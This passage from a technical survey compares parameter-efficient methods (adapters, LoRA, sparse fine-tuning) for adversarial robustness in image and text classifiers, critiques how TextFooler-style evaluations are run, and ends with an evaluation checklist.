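An operator who doesn't know whether an image is adversarial can average the two tokens, with $\beta$ as the clean token's weight. This is a model soup of two networks that differ in only 768 numbers. The table compares its clean accuracy with results for a soup of two whole networks, one trained on clean images and the other on adversarial ones.

| $\beta$ | Two tokens, clean (%) | Two networks, clean (%) | Two networks, under attack (%) |
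|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.25 | 76.88 | 56.19 |
| 0.1 | 78.63 | 28.72 | 8.56 |
| 0.3 | 79.74 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 81.49 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 83.05 | 1.72 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 83.69 | 78.56 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 83.76 | 82.64 | 0.00 |

An equal average of the two separate networks is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. With averaged tokens, accuracy under attack falls gradually from 52.19% as $\beta$ rises from 0. Rebuffi and colleagues plot the intermediate values but don't list them. Values of $\beta$ slightly outside the range from 0 to 1 also worked, with 52.26% accuracy under attack at $\beta = -0.05$ and 83.81% clean accuracy at $\beta = 1.05$.

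The two adapter tokens are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.14, so averaging does not depend on them being nearly the same. The shared network around them probably matters more. Rebuffi and colleagues say they have no theory to explain why averaging works.

Averaging the two tokens' predictions balanced clean accuracy and accuracy under attack better than averaging the tokens themselves did, but it takes two passes through the network for each image.

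They also tested soups on ImageNet and seven variants, such as sketches and blurred photographs. The best soup, at $\beta = 0.9$, averaged 61.23%, 4.00 points above a strong network from earlier work. Nearly all of that lead comes from the joint training, since the clean token alone averaged 61.18%.

### Starting from a robust model

Hua and colleagues froze the network for most of their methods. They started from two models, one with ordinary ImageNet pretraining and one with adversarial ImageNet pretraining at a bound of 4/255. They then fine-tuned each model on a smaller dataset, using seven PGD steps with a bound of 8/255.

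The next table shows the accuracy of the ViT-B/16 network under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255. The last column shows results for fine-tuning the robust model on clean data, so any robustness there comes from pretraining. The prompts are ten trainable vectors at each layer, similar to the prefixes in prefix tuning.

| Trained parameters | CIFAR-10, ordinary start | CIFAR-10, robust start | Caltech-256, ordinary start | Caltech-256, robust start | Caltech-256, robust start, clean fine-tuning |
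|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.5 | 51.6 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 6.4 |
| Bottleneck adapters | 29.1 | 52.6 | 10.9 | 46.5 | 9.7 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 47.7 | 56.3 | 1.1 | 45.2 | 6.5 |
| Biases | 31.2 | 52.9 | 16.1 | 47.2 | 4.1 |
| Prompts | 31.4 | 54.3 | 9.9 | 46.8 | 9.0 |
| Final layer only | 0.2 | 35.8 | 0.5 | 48.2 | 32.7 |

The starting model mattered most for the small modules. Starting from a robust model added 23.5 points for bottleneck adapters on CIFAR-10 but only 1.2 for full fine-tuning. This suggests that a small module can adapt a network that is already robust but has trouble making a non-robust one robust. Adversarial pretraining also takes compute, so adapters save compute here only if a suitable robust model already exists.

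Hua and colleagues also tried CLIP, which was pretrained on a much larger set of images and captions but without adversarial training. The extra data did not make up for this, and bottleneck adapters on CLIP reached only 28.5% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

Some of the low figures reflect failed training. LoRA's 1.1% on Caltech-256 came with a clean accuracy of 1.0%, so the model had barely learned the task. On CIFAR-10, with an ordinary start, LoRA did nearly as well as full fine-tuning. The claim that small modules need a robust start is therefore better supported for bottleneck adapters, biases and prompts than for LoRA.

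The results in the last column weaken the argument that freezing the pretrained weights preserves robustness. Adapters left all of the robust pretrained weights unchanged, but the model had only 9.7% accuracy under attack after clean fine-tuning. Training only the final layer retained 32.7%, because it also leaves the features unchanged.

That result led Hua and colleagues to develop a two-stage method, robust linear initialisation (RoLI). It first trains only the final layer on adversarial images, then uses that layer as the starting point for adversarially training a module or the whole network. RoLI raised clean accuracy by an average of 3.88 points and accuracy under PGD by an average of 2.44 points across four fine-tuning methods and five datasets.

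Small modules gained less than this average suggests. Full fine-tuning improved by 6.2 points under PGD, LoRA by 2.2, bottleneck adapters by 0.9 and biases by 0.5. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird species, RoLI made all three small modules less robust. Full fine-tuning gained most on Stanford Dogs, where it ended with the same clean accuracy and AutoAttack results as training the final layer alone, so the second stage seems to have changed almost nothing there.

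Hua and colleagues describe initializing both LoRA matrices to zero in RoLI. Neither matrix would then receive a gradient, so LoRA could not learn, yet their CIFAR-10 results show that it did. The usual practice of initializing only $B$ to zero is the safe choice for anyone reproducing RoLI.

Two rounds of adversarial training are slow, but one-step attacks may be enough. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* used them in both stages of RoLI with full fine-tuning. Accuracy under attack was 0.08 points lower than with PGD at a bound of 4/255 and 1.22 points lower at 8/255, while PGD took 4.2 times as long. Rebuffi and colleagues' networks had no robustness after one-step training, but they were trained from scratch, so one-step training may need a robust initialization to work.

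### How robustness changes during clean fine-tuning

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li tracked robustness throughout ordinary fine-tuning, with no adversarial training at any stage. Li fine-tuned 231 models, all starting from a vision transformer with ordinary ImageNet pretraining, and tested them with 15 PGD steps at a small bound of 1/255. On Caltech-256, accuracy under attack rose to about 25% in the first 400 updates, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. Clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 updates.

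Two clean baselines can therefore differ in robustness just because one was trained longer. This could easily distort a comparison between adapters and full fine-tuning, which are often trained for different numbers of epochs.

Li scored each method by the area under the curve of its best trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness. Bottleneck adapters scored higher than full fine-tuning on two datasets, lower on two and the same on one. LoRA scored higher than full fine-tuning on four of the five. Training only the biases was best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Compacter, a compressed form of adapter, was best on the other three.

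The published text assigns some margins to the wrong datasets. Based on the scores, Compacter is 24% above average on Caltech-256 and 57.5% above average on Stanford Dogs, but the text swaps these figures. It also swaps the two margins for bias training. On Caltech-256, Compacter actually leads bias training by only 0.34 to 0.33.

### Low-rank and sparse training from an ordinary start

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FullLoRA*, tried to make an ordinary ImageNet model robust with LoRA alone. They compared a cleanly trained network with an adversarially trained one and found the largest differences in the scales and offsets of the normalisation layers. LoRA leaves those frozen, so they put a trainable normalisation step in front of each module:

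$$W_0x + BA\cdot \mathrm{LN}(x)$$

Yuan and colleagues also added modules to the patch-embedding layer and the final classifier. The normalisation depends on the input, so $BA$ can no longer be merged into $W_0$, although they describe the extra computation as negligible.

Training used ten PGD steps and adversarial images only. The table gives results for ViT-B, where both kinds of LoRA have rank 32 and about 5 million trainable parameters. Yuan and colleagues give a bound of 8/255 for all their attacks.

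| Dataset | Trained parameters | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All | 82.83 | 48.26 | 11.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LoRA | 84.11 | 45.13 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | FullLoRA | 87.16 | 46.97 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | All | 61.02 | 27.49 | 11.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LoRA | 63.91 | 22.53 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | FullLoRA | 61.23 | 25.80 | 8.4 |
| ImageNet | All | 73.82 | 47.39 | 207 |
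| ImageNet | LoRA | 73.84 | 42.32 | 151 |
| ImageNet | FullLoRA | 73.98 | 45.17 | 153 |

Full fine-tuning was the most robust on all three datasets. Plain LoRA trailed it by 3 to 5 points, and FullLoRA closed more than half of that gap. In the CIFAR-10 ablation, the extra modules raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.1 points, and the normalisation added another 0.7. The normalisation raised clean accuracy more, by 1.6 points.

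Raising the rank from 8 to 64 also increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.1% to 47.1%. Liu and colleagues found no benefit from a higher rank on adversarial SQuAD, but they trained on clean text. The image result fits the idea that adversarial training needs more capacity than clean training.

LoRA cut training time by about a quarter. Based on the number of passes with ten ascent steps, freezing the weights should save only about 4% of the computation. One possible reason for the larger saving is that the full fine-tuning code also computed unused weight gradients during the attack.

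The newest method drops added modules altogether. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, introduced SAFT, which updates about 5% of the network's existing weights and freezes the rest. It begins with one epoch of adversarial training, during which it records the average size of each weight's gradient:

$$s_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\nabla_{\theta_i} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right|\,\right]$$

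The weights with the largest scores stay trainable for the rest of training. In ViT-B on CIFAR-10, the top 5% of weights accounted for 67.7% of the total score.

SAFT also starts from an ordinary ImageNet model and uses a bound of 8/255. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B, it beat LoRA by 3.04 points on clean images and 2.83 points under a 20-step PGD attack. It trained 3.1 million weights, compared with LoRA's 4.7 million. It also did better than full fine-tuning on ViT-B under all four attacks, though not on the two other transformers.

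The advantage over full fine-tuning may be partly due to a weak baseline. An adversarially fine-tuned ViT-B that Wang and colleagues analyse had 43.6% accuracy under 20 PGD steps, while Yuan and colleagues' fully fine-tuned ViT-B reached 52.9% on the same dataset and with the same bound.

Wang and colleagues call the selected weights "robustness-critical". When they set these weights to zero, accuracy under attack fell from 43.6% to 3.7%. Zeroing a random 5% of weights lowered it only to 39.5%. But zeroing the selected weights also reduced clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%, so the network needs them for ordinary classification too.

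SAFT changes the shared network itself. If several products use that network, an operator would have to store the changes and their positions for each task, then add and remove them as needed.

### Models that match images with text

In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied LoRA to BLIP, a pretrained model that can find the caption for a picture or the picture for a caption. Their method, AdvLoRA, freezes BLIP's weights, which have had no adversarial training, and trains the LoRA modules on images altered by PGD. They note that the bound for such attacks is usually below 8/255.

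AdvLoRA differs from ordinary LoRA in how it initializes the two LoRA matrices, $A$ and $B$. It clusters the vectors in each weight matrix $W_0$, builds $A$ and $B$ from the cluster centres and the distances to them, and adjusts the two matrices until their product is close to $W_0$. A trainable number $\alpha$ scales this product, so the model uses $W_0 + \alpha AB$. If $AB$ is close to $W_0$, the model starts with roughly $(1+\alpha)W_0$. Unless $\alpha$ starts near zero, AdvLoRA therefore loses LoRA's useful property of leaving the model unchanged at first.

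Ji and colleagues first tested conventional ways of adapting such models, including full fine-tuning and ordinary LoRA, against attack. Average performance on MSCOCO (images) and MSR-VTT (videos) was about 31% lower with the altered data. They found that ordinary LoRA was still not robust after adversarial training and report that AdvLoRA did better.

The AdvLoRA experiments left the captions unaltered because people easily notice changes to text. That is a good reason if a person reads the caption, but many systems process text that nobody reads. The experiments did not test whether AdvLoRA resists a misspelled or reworded caption.

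### Vision and text compared

| | Vision | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation set | Any change to the pixels within a numerical bound, usually 4/255 or 8/255 | Rewritten sentences that pass similarity checks, or embedding perturbations that may match no real text |
| Gradient access | Gradients lead directly to an image the attacker can send | Gradients reach only the word vectors; many rewriting attacks use just the model's scores |
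| Frozen weights | None in Rebuffi and colleagues' network; most in SAFT; all pretrained weights with LoRA or adapters | Usually all pretrained weights while the module trains |
| Robust starting models | Available for ImageNet, with large benefits for small modules | The main methods start from ordinary pretrained models or clean classifiers |
| Standard attacks | PGD during training, AutoAttack as a common final test | TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and others, with no single attack in AutoAttack's role |
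| Purpose | Resisting changes that people can't see, and sometimes better clean accuracy | Resisting rewording, misspellings or jailbreaks, and sometimes better clean accuracy on small datasets |

The vision finding that carries over best to text is that clean and adversarial modules can be interpolated. AdpMixup does this with adapters, as the token soup does with tokens, and in both fields averaging modules worked better than averaging whole models. However, Rebuffi and colleagues trained both tokens jointly with the surrounding network, while AdpMixup trains each adapter separately on a frozen model. The smooth averaging of tokens is therefore encouraging for text adapters but doesn't guarantee that they will behave the same way.

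Hua and colleagues' clean fine-tuning results probably apply to language models too. Their adapters, trained on clean data, lost most of a robust model's protection even though the model's weights didn't change. A text adapter also changes the features that later layers receive, so it would probably need adversarial training even if the language model were already robust.

The benefit of starting from a robust model is harder to transfer to text. In the closest text experiment, adversarially pretraining BERT with CreAT brought only a small gain compared with those for images. RoLI's first stage would be easier to try, because a BERT classifier with adapters also begins with a random final layer, and training that layer first would take little compute.

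Rebuffi and colleagues' network had 52.19% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, and PlugAT had 20.8% on SST-2, but these figures cannot be compared directly because the two datasets have different baselines. A classifier that gave every input the same label would score 0.1% on ImageNet and about 50% on SST-2, and no attack could lower these scores because changing the input would not change the label. PlugAT is accurate on clean sentences, but its accuracy under attack is below the SST-2 baseline.

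Attack strength has no common scale across vision and language either. On Stanford Dogs, Hua and colleagues' bottleneck adapters scored 68.5% under AutoAttack with a perturbation bound of 4/255 and 36.3% with 8/255, but no rule converts these bounds into a number of replaced words.

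## Measuring whether a trained adapter is robust

Zheng and colleagues report that undefended BERT-base keeps 4.9% accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler, while Nguyen and Le report 52.5%. Both classifiers have 92.5% clean accuracy, so the gap must come from the tests. PlugAT's 20.8% is about four times the undefended model's accuracy in the first test, but less than half its accuracy in the second.

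A third measurement supports the lower figure. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, found that ordinary BERT-base kept 6.3%.

### Why one model scores 4.9% and 52.5%

One possible cause is the attack's similarity thresholds. All three teams ran TextFooler from TextAttack, an open-source library of text attacks. Two kept the default settings, while Nguyen and Le required a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 between a word and its replacement, and 0.84 between the two sentences. The defaults are 0.5 for words and about 0.84 for sentences, so only the word threshold differs. A stricter threshold leaves fewer replacements to try. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* found that constraints strict enough to preserve meaning and grammar cut attack success by more than 70 points, so thresholds alone could explain a 48-point gap.

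The other candidate is a fixed adversarial set. In the earlier version of their work, Nguyen and Le describe attacking the original model once, saving the altered sentences, and testing every later model on them. The published results must also come from a fixed set, because BERT trained only on TextFooler examples scores 23.6% on clean SST-2 but 68.6% on adversarial SST-2. A fresh attack counts a sentence the model already gets wrong as wrong, so accuracy under attack can never exceed clean accuracy. Zheng and colleagues ran a new attack on each model, as shown by their differing query counts.

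A fixed set of adversarial examples does not necessarily help the undefended model. If the set includes the attack's result for every test sentence, the model that was attacked scores exactly its accuracy under attack. If the set includes only the successful alterations, that model scores zero. A score of 52.5% therefore means either the strict attack often failed or the examples came from an attack on a different model.

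The scores themselves contain a clue, because a percentage based on $n$ sentences must be a whole number divided by $n$. Nguyen and Le report 16 scores for undefended RoBERTa and its whole-model baselines on SST-2 under BAE, with at most one known attack. Fifteen of them are exact fifty-eighths, such as 17/58 (29.3%) and 23/58 (39.7%). Under TextFooler, 15 of 16 are multiples of 0.5%, which fits a set of 200. (AdpMixup's own scores mostly fit neither size, perhaps because they are averages of several runs.)

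The 58 sentences are more likely to be the successful alterations BAE found under Nguyen and Le's strict sentence threshold of 0.94 than a random sample of SST-2's 872 test sentences, because 58 would be an odd sample size. Undefended RoBERTa got 29.3% of them right, so it can't be the model that BAE attacked. The earlier version names RoBERTa-base as the attacked model but lists training settings for RoBERTa-large, which would be consistent with this.

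If they built BERT's set in the same way, the 52.5% is the share of another model's adversarial examples that BERT classifies correctly, not its accuracy under attack. A small experiment could separate the two causes by attacking one BERT with the default thresholds and again with the strict ones, then scoring both saved sets on a second BERT trained from another seed.

### What a fixed set can hide

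Fixed test sets take little compute to use, and people only need to check the labels once. But they reflect the weaknesses of one model, and they may contain far more examples of one label than another.

In Nguyen and Le's earlier version, RoBERTa trained only on PWWS examples scored 50.9% on clean SST-2 and 74.6% on the adversarial set. Both scores stayed within 0.1 points of those values when they averaged in the clean model's weights at 10%, 20% and 30%. A model whose scores stay the same when its weights change that much is probably giving every sentence the same label.

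A model that always answers "positive" scores 50.9% on the clean test sentences, because that share of them is positive. If it scores 74.6% on the adversarial set, about three-quarters of that set's sentences are positive. It would then roughly match the best defence while ignoring its input, since on the same set the undefended model scored 67.7%, joint training 74.2% and averaged adapters 74.7%. Such an imbalance is also further evidence that the set is a selection, since altering all 872 sentences would have left the labels almost evenly split.

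### Models that do worse than guessing

BERT's results on SST-2 are stranger. The table gives Nguyen and Le's scores for BERT trained on clean text and BERT trained only on adversarial text from one attack.

| Attack | Clean-trained, adversarial set (%) | Adversarial-only, adversarial set (%) | Adversarial-only, clean text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 40.2 | 82.6 | 19.3 |
| TextBugger | 50.9 | 76.6 | 23.2 |
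| TextFooler | 52.5 | 68.6 | 23.6 |
| DeepWordBug | 40.3 | 67.0 | 47.4 |
| PSO | 40.4 | 57.1 | 86.4 |
| BAE | 27.7 | 35.5 | 88.0 |

A model that had learned nothing would score about 50% on clean text, so one that scores 19.3% has learned something about sentiment but usually predicts the opposite label.

Selection could cause this, because giving the opposite of an ordinary classifier's answer is always right on examples chosen for fooling it. If a model reverses a share $r$ of the answers of a classifier that is 92.5% accurate, and does so equally often for right and wrong answers, its clean accuracy is

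$$0.925(1-r) + 0.075\,r$$

Complete reversal gives 7.5%. The observed 19.3% and 23.6% correspond to reversing 86% and 81% of the answers.

The table supports this reading only in part. PWWS training brought the largest gain on the adversarial set and the lowest clean accuracy, while BAE training brought the smallest gain and the highest clean accuracy. But PSO and TextFooler training both gained about 16 points, with clean accuracies of 86.4% and 23.6% respectively. If selection alone were enough, models trained on PSO or BAE examples should have learned reversal too. Yet BERT trained on PSO and BAE examples together scored 18.8% on clean text, so either Nguyen and Le built the combined set differently or one of the figures is wrong. The effect is also weaker on QNLI, where models trained only on TextFooler or PWWS examples kept about 76%.

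A more mundane explanation is that the labels are swapped in the files of adversarial examples. Correcting them would change 19.3% to 80.7%. Changes in meaning are a less likely cause, because they would have to make the labels wrong for most of the altered sentences, and Jin and colleagues' readers disagreed on only 8% of film-review sentences.

These checks could decide the matter:

- **Read the stored labels.** Comparing a few dozen altered sentences with their originals would reveal a coding error at once.
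- **Remove the selection.** Apply the same substitutions to every training sentence, whether or not they fool anything. If clean accuracy returns to normal, selection was the cause. If it stays near 20%, the reversal explanation is wrong.
- **Remake the examples during training.** A model that reverses its answers is easy to attack, and fresh examples would penalise it.

Whatever the cause, the 82.6% is not robustness in any useful sense. Under a fresh attack, that model could score at most 19.3%.

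### Attacking the whole system

An attacker facing AdpMixup would send text to the complete system, which measures entropies, sets $\beta$ and mixes the adapters before it answers. A sentence $x$ with label $y$ is safe only if the attack finds no permitted rewriting $x'$ for which

$$\arg\max_k\; f_k\big(x';\;\theta_0 + \beta(x')\,\phi_{clean} + (1-\beta(x'))\,\phi_{adv}\big) \neq y$$

Here $f_k$ is the score for label $k$. Each substitution changes the mixture $\beta(x')$ as well as the text, so examples made against one fixed model do not cover what an attacker could do.

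This test needs no new attack, because TextFooler uses only the model's scores. A tester can wrap the entropy calculation, the mixing and the final prediction in one function and attack that function. With one known attack, each query takes three passes through the network. At PlugAT's average of 126.5 queries per sentence, attacking all 872 sentences would take about 330,000 passes, which is practical on a single graphics card.

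An attacker who knows the mixing rule can do better by continuing to substitute words after the label flips, until the clean adapter is confidently wrong. AdpMixup is especially vulnerable to this because it skips the adversarial adapter whenever the coefficient computed from the clean adapter's entropy is at least 0.4. With the earlier example's entropy bounds of 0.01 and 0.65 nats, the coefficient reaches 0.4 when the entropy falls to 0.394 nats. The attacker therefore only has to lower the clean adapter's probability for the correct label from just under 50% to about 13% to keep the adversarial adapter from running.

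Testers should report results both for attackers who know the rule and for attackers who don't. Many real attackers won't know it, so protection against them is useful, but if a defence fails once an attacker reads the paper, testers shouldn't claim that it offers more than that.

Wang and colleagues' defence uses a randomised calculation, so the same sentence may get slightly different scores each time. An attack that ranks words by small changes in score could then rank them wrongly. Fixing the random numbers, or averaging several queries, would show how much of the robustness depends on the randomness.

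### Query budgets and several attacks

A limit on queries favours the defended model, because attacks on it need more queries. Zheng and colleagues report that on IMDB, BERT-Attack made an average of 1,572 queries per review against ordinary BERT and 2,777 against BERT with PlugAT. With a cap of 2,000, many attacks on the defended model would end early and count as successful defences. Letting the attack finish, then plotting accuracy against the number of queries, is better.

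Average query counts are also hard to compare between papers. Zheng and colleagues average over the attacker's queries in general, while Wang and colleagues describe their count as the number needed for success. Failed attacks tend to use the most queries because they try every word, so including them raises the average.

The most important measure is the share of sentences the model still classifies correctly under every attack tried, the counterpart of MixAT's worst-case rate. This share can't exceed the model's lowest accuracy under any single attack, which for PlugAT on SST-2 was 15.6%, under BERT-Attack.

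### Checking that labels survive

Some successful attacks change the correct answer, and the model is then right to change its prediction. Let $C$ be clean accuracy, $A$ accuracy under attack, and $v$ the share of successful alterations that people still give the original label. Counting the invalid ones as survivors gives

$$A + (1-v)(C-A)$$

This is an upper limit, because the attack might have found a valid alteration of the same sentence if it had kept looking.

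With $v = 0.92$, the agreement Jin and colleagues found for film reviews, ordinary BERT's score rises from 4.9% to 11.9% and PlugAT's from 20.8% to 26.5%. PlugAT's lead shrinks slightly, from 15.9 to 14.6 points. But an attack on a robust model usually has to change more words, which may change the correct label more often. If $v$ were 0.85 for PlugAT and still 0.92 for BERT, PlugAT's score would be 31.6% and its lead 19.7 points. People therefore need to check examples from each model separately, without seeing the original sentence or its label.

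Strict thresholds like Nguyen and Le's reduce this problem but also weaken the attack. Both settings are defensible, but their scores can't be compared with each other.

### Random seeds and repeated measurements

Zheng et al. and Wang et al. tested several of the same methods with BERT-base on SST-2 against TextFooler with default settings. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Training | Zheng and colleagues (%) | Wang and colleagues (%) |
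|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| PGD | 16.5 | 12.6 |
| FreeLB | 14.4 | 10.8 |
| TAVAT | 13.5 | 12.2 |
| InfoBERT | 18.3 | 8.3 |
| PlugAT | 20.8 | – |
| PuRe | – | 30.4 |

InfoBERT has the best result of the four full-model defences in one column and the worst in the other. Its two results differ by ten points, four times PlugAT's lead over InfoBERT in the first column. Zheng and colleagues used the development set and Wang and colleagues the test set, and their training settings probably differ, so random seeds may not explain the whole difference. But a lead of two or three points from a single run means little when results vary this much between laboratories.

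The random seed affects both the adapter and the adversarial examples generated against it. Training five models and attacking only the best one would hide how much robustness varies across seeds.

### Controls

Comparing the adapter with full-model adversarial training shows whether training only the small module reduces robustness. Both should use the same perturbations and number of ascent steps, and their settings should be tuned with similar effort. PlugAT includes this comparison.

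That comparison lacks a clean module of equal size, so some of PlugAT's gain over ordinary BERT could come from the 40 extra vectors. Nguyen and Le's earlier version reports the clean adapters' accuracy on clean text (96.7% on SST-2) and the adversarial adapters' accuracy on adversarial text. It omits the clean adapters' accuracy on adversarial text, which is the figure needed to judge the mixture.

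PuRe, the method in the last row of the table, is a harder control because it uses no adversarial examples. It changes how BERT turns its final word vectors into a prediction. For each sentence, it finds the direction $v_1$ that accounts for the most variation in the matrix $X$ of those vectors, and removes it:

$$X \leftarrow X - (Xv_1)v_1^{T}$$

If two words have vectors $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, the dominant direction is $(1, 0)$, and removing it leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. A self-attention step without trainable parameters then combines the words, and ordinary fine-tuning trains the whole network. Wang and colleagues argue that attacks exploit a few dominant directions, so spreading the information more evenly leaves fewer weaknesses to exploit.

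On SST-2, PuRe raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3% to 30.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.1% to 90.9%. It also had the best TextFooler result on four of the other five datasets in the main comparison. Wang and colleagues also tried adding up to four prepared adversarial examples for each training sentence. This improved robustness, but the gains levelled off below PuRe's.

PuRe's results call for some caution because its batch size and learning rate were tuned, while the other defences used their published default settings. PuRe also helped Qwen2.5, a newer text-generating model, much less. Accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 5.7% to 9.1%, and accuracy under PWWS stayed at 16.9%. Removing three directions instead of one raised TextFooler accuracy to 13.2%.

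An adapter trained on adversarial text should still have to outperform methods like PuRe on the same BERT model. PuRe adds no parameters, so a tester could also apply it to a frozen model with an adapter trained on clean text. If that combination performed as well as the adversarially trained adapter, training on adversarial examples would be hard to justify.

### Old attacks and certified robustness

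The attacks usually used to test robustness are several years old. Wang and colleagues tested PuRe in 2025 with attacks from 2018 to 2020, partly because TextAttack has little support for newer ones. Language models can now reword whole sentences, as they do in rewriting attacks on chat models, and *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tests inserted content as well as substitutions. A model that withstands TextFooler may fail against reworded sentences or inserted content.

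Certified robustness tries to escape this dependence on particular attacks. A certificate is a proof that no permitted substitution changes the prediction, whether or not any attack could find it. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, limit how far each output $F_i$ can move when the input changes by $\delta$:

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

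$M$ bounds the network's slopes and $T$ bounds its curvature, and training penalises both. Suppose an input has two numbers that change by 0.4 and 0.5, and their slope bounds are 0.5 and 0.2. The first term is $0.5(0.4) + 0.2(0.5) = 0.30$. If every entry of $T$ is 0.1, the second term adds about 0.04.

However, the curvature term doesn't strengthen the guarantee. $M$ limits the slope at every permitted input, so if the straight path from $x$ to $x+\delta$ stays within that region, the first term already bounds the whole change, and adding the curvature term can only loosen the bound. Any benefit from penalising curvature must therefore come from its effect on training. The curvature term would help the guarantee if the first term used the actual slope at $x$, which is often much smaller than the worst case.

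The main results aren't certificates either. Bouri and colleagues describe 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions in ten topics, as "certified robust accuracy", but the figure comes from running the PSO attack. They also measure accuracy under attack only on inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, so it can exceed the model's clean accuracy of 63.3%. Multiplying the two gives the share of all inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The table gives this share for S-GBT and for GBM, an earlier method that bounds only the slopes.

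| Dataset and network | Method | Clean (%) | Surviving PSO, of those correct (%) | Surviving PSO, of all inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | GBM | 90.2 | 84.3 | 76.0 |
| IMDB, convolutional | S-GBT | 79.4 | 92.3 | 73.3 |
| IMDB, LSTM | GBM | 89.6 | 84.3 | 75.5 |
| IMDB, LSTM | S-GBT | 88.4 | 92.4 | 81.7 |
| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | GBM | 72.8 | 67.3 | 49.0 |
| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | S-GBT | 63.3 | 90.7 | 57.4 |
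| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | GBM | 73.0 | 68.6 | 50.1 |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | S-GBT | 66.4 | 89.8 | 59.6 |

S-GBT's largest lead, on Yahoo! Answers, falls from 23.4 points to 8.4, and on IMDB the convolutional network does worse with S-GBT than with GBM. This comparison assumes that GBM was measured in the same way.

Certificates of this kind are still far from covering adapters. Bouri and colleagues derive their bounds for convolutional networks and LSTMs, an older recurrent design, with one fixed vector per word. For the LSTM, they compute the bound only for the last step in each direction, which does not cover a whole sentence. The permitted substitutes are each word's eight nearest neighbours within a set distance, so the guarantee does not cover deletions or synonyms outside that list. A bound for BERT would also have to account for all the frozen layers, and adapter training can reduce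 only the adapter's contribution to it.

### Checklist

1. **Describe the attack completely.** Give the library version, every similarity threshold, the query limit and the number of test sentences. Run the default settings too, so that others can compare.
2. **Attack the undefended model first.** If its score is far from published results under the same settings, find out why before testing any defence.
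3. **Run the attack anew on every model.** Report clean accuracy, accuracy under attack over all inputs, and attack success rate. Accuracy under attack above clean accuracy means that something is wrong.
4. **Treat fixed sets as a supplement.** State which model the examples came from, whether failed attacks are included, and what a model that always gives the same label would score.
5. **Attack the complete system.** Include any mixing, filtering, test-time tuning or randomness, and give one attacker full knowledge of the rules.
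6. **Use several kinds of attack.** Include word substitutions, misspellings and paraphrases, with at least one kind that training did not use. Report the share of inputs that survive all of them.
7. **Have people check the labels.** Three readers and 100 successful examples per model are a reasonable minimum.
8. **Repeat with at least five seeds.** Attack each trained model and report the spread.
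9. **Include the controls.** Test a clean adapter of equal size, full-model adversarial training, and a recent defence that uses no adversarial examples, with equal effort spent on choosing the settings of each.
10. **Save everything.** Publish the altered sentences, their original labels and each model's predictions, so that a reader can trace a strange result to its cause.

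## Testing a claim that a method works across tasks

The claim that a method works across tasks can mean that the same training procedure succeeds when repeated on each task, or that an adapter module trained on one task also protects the model on another. Each meaning needs its own experiment, because evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Claims that the method resists unfamiliar attacks or works on other models also need their own experiments. These experiments add to the checks for a single task.

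### Four claims and the evidence for each

| Claim | What stays the same | What changes | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained recipe | The training procedure and its settings | The task, with a new module for each | Results on several kinds of task, each with a clean module and full-model adversarial training as controls |
| Task transfer | The trained module | The task | The target's own classifier with no defence, with the transferred module, and with a module trained on the target |
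| Unseen attacks | The module and the task | The attack | A fresh attack of a kind that training did not use |
| Other models | The training procedure | The frozen model | Retraining on models of different families and sizes |

A method that works when retrained on each task spares an operator from designing a new defence every time. Reusing a trained module across tasks would save much more work, because one adversarially trained module could protect many classifiers built on the same frozen model. This is also harder to achieve, since a module trained on film reviews may have learned only which word substitutions are harmless in film reviews.

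Moving an adapter to another model nearly always requires retraining it. BERT-base uses vectors of 768 numbers and RoBERTa-large uses 1,024, so an adapter trained for one does not even fit into the other.

### AdpMixup on five datasets

Nguyen and Le retrained AdpMixup's adapters for each of five datasets, so their results are evidence of how well the method works when it is retrained for each task. The five tasks are fairly similar. SST-2 and IMDB both involve classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and MRPC, QNLI and RTE each involve a yes-or-no judgment about a pair of texts. No task has more than two labels, and none requires the model to tag words or write text.

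The table breaks down the averages for word attacks by dataset. Each cell gives adversarial accuracy with no defence, with joint training and with AdpMixup, averaged over four attacks that were also used in training. The lead is AdpMixup's accuracy minus that of joint training, calculated before rounding.

| Dataset | Test examples | RoBERTa (%) | Lead | BERT (%) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
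| MRPC | 408 | 56.0 / 62.9 / 66.1 | 3.3 | 60.7 / 69.5 / 70.6 | 1.1 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 57.7 / 66.8 / 69.7 | 3.0 | 60.2 / 67.7 / 73.1 | 5.4 |
| RTE | 277 | 36.6 / 63.8 / 71.6 | 7.8 | 36.6 / 48.0 / 52.3 | 4.3 |
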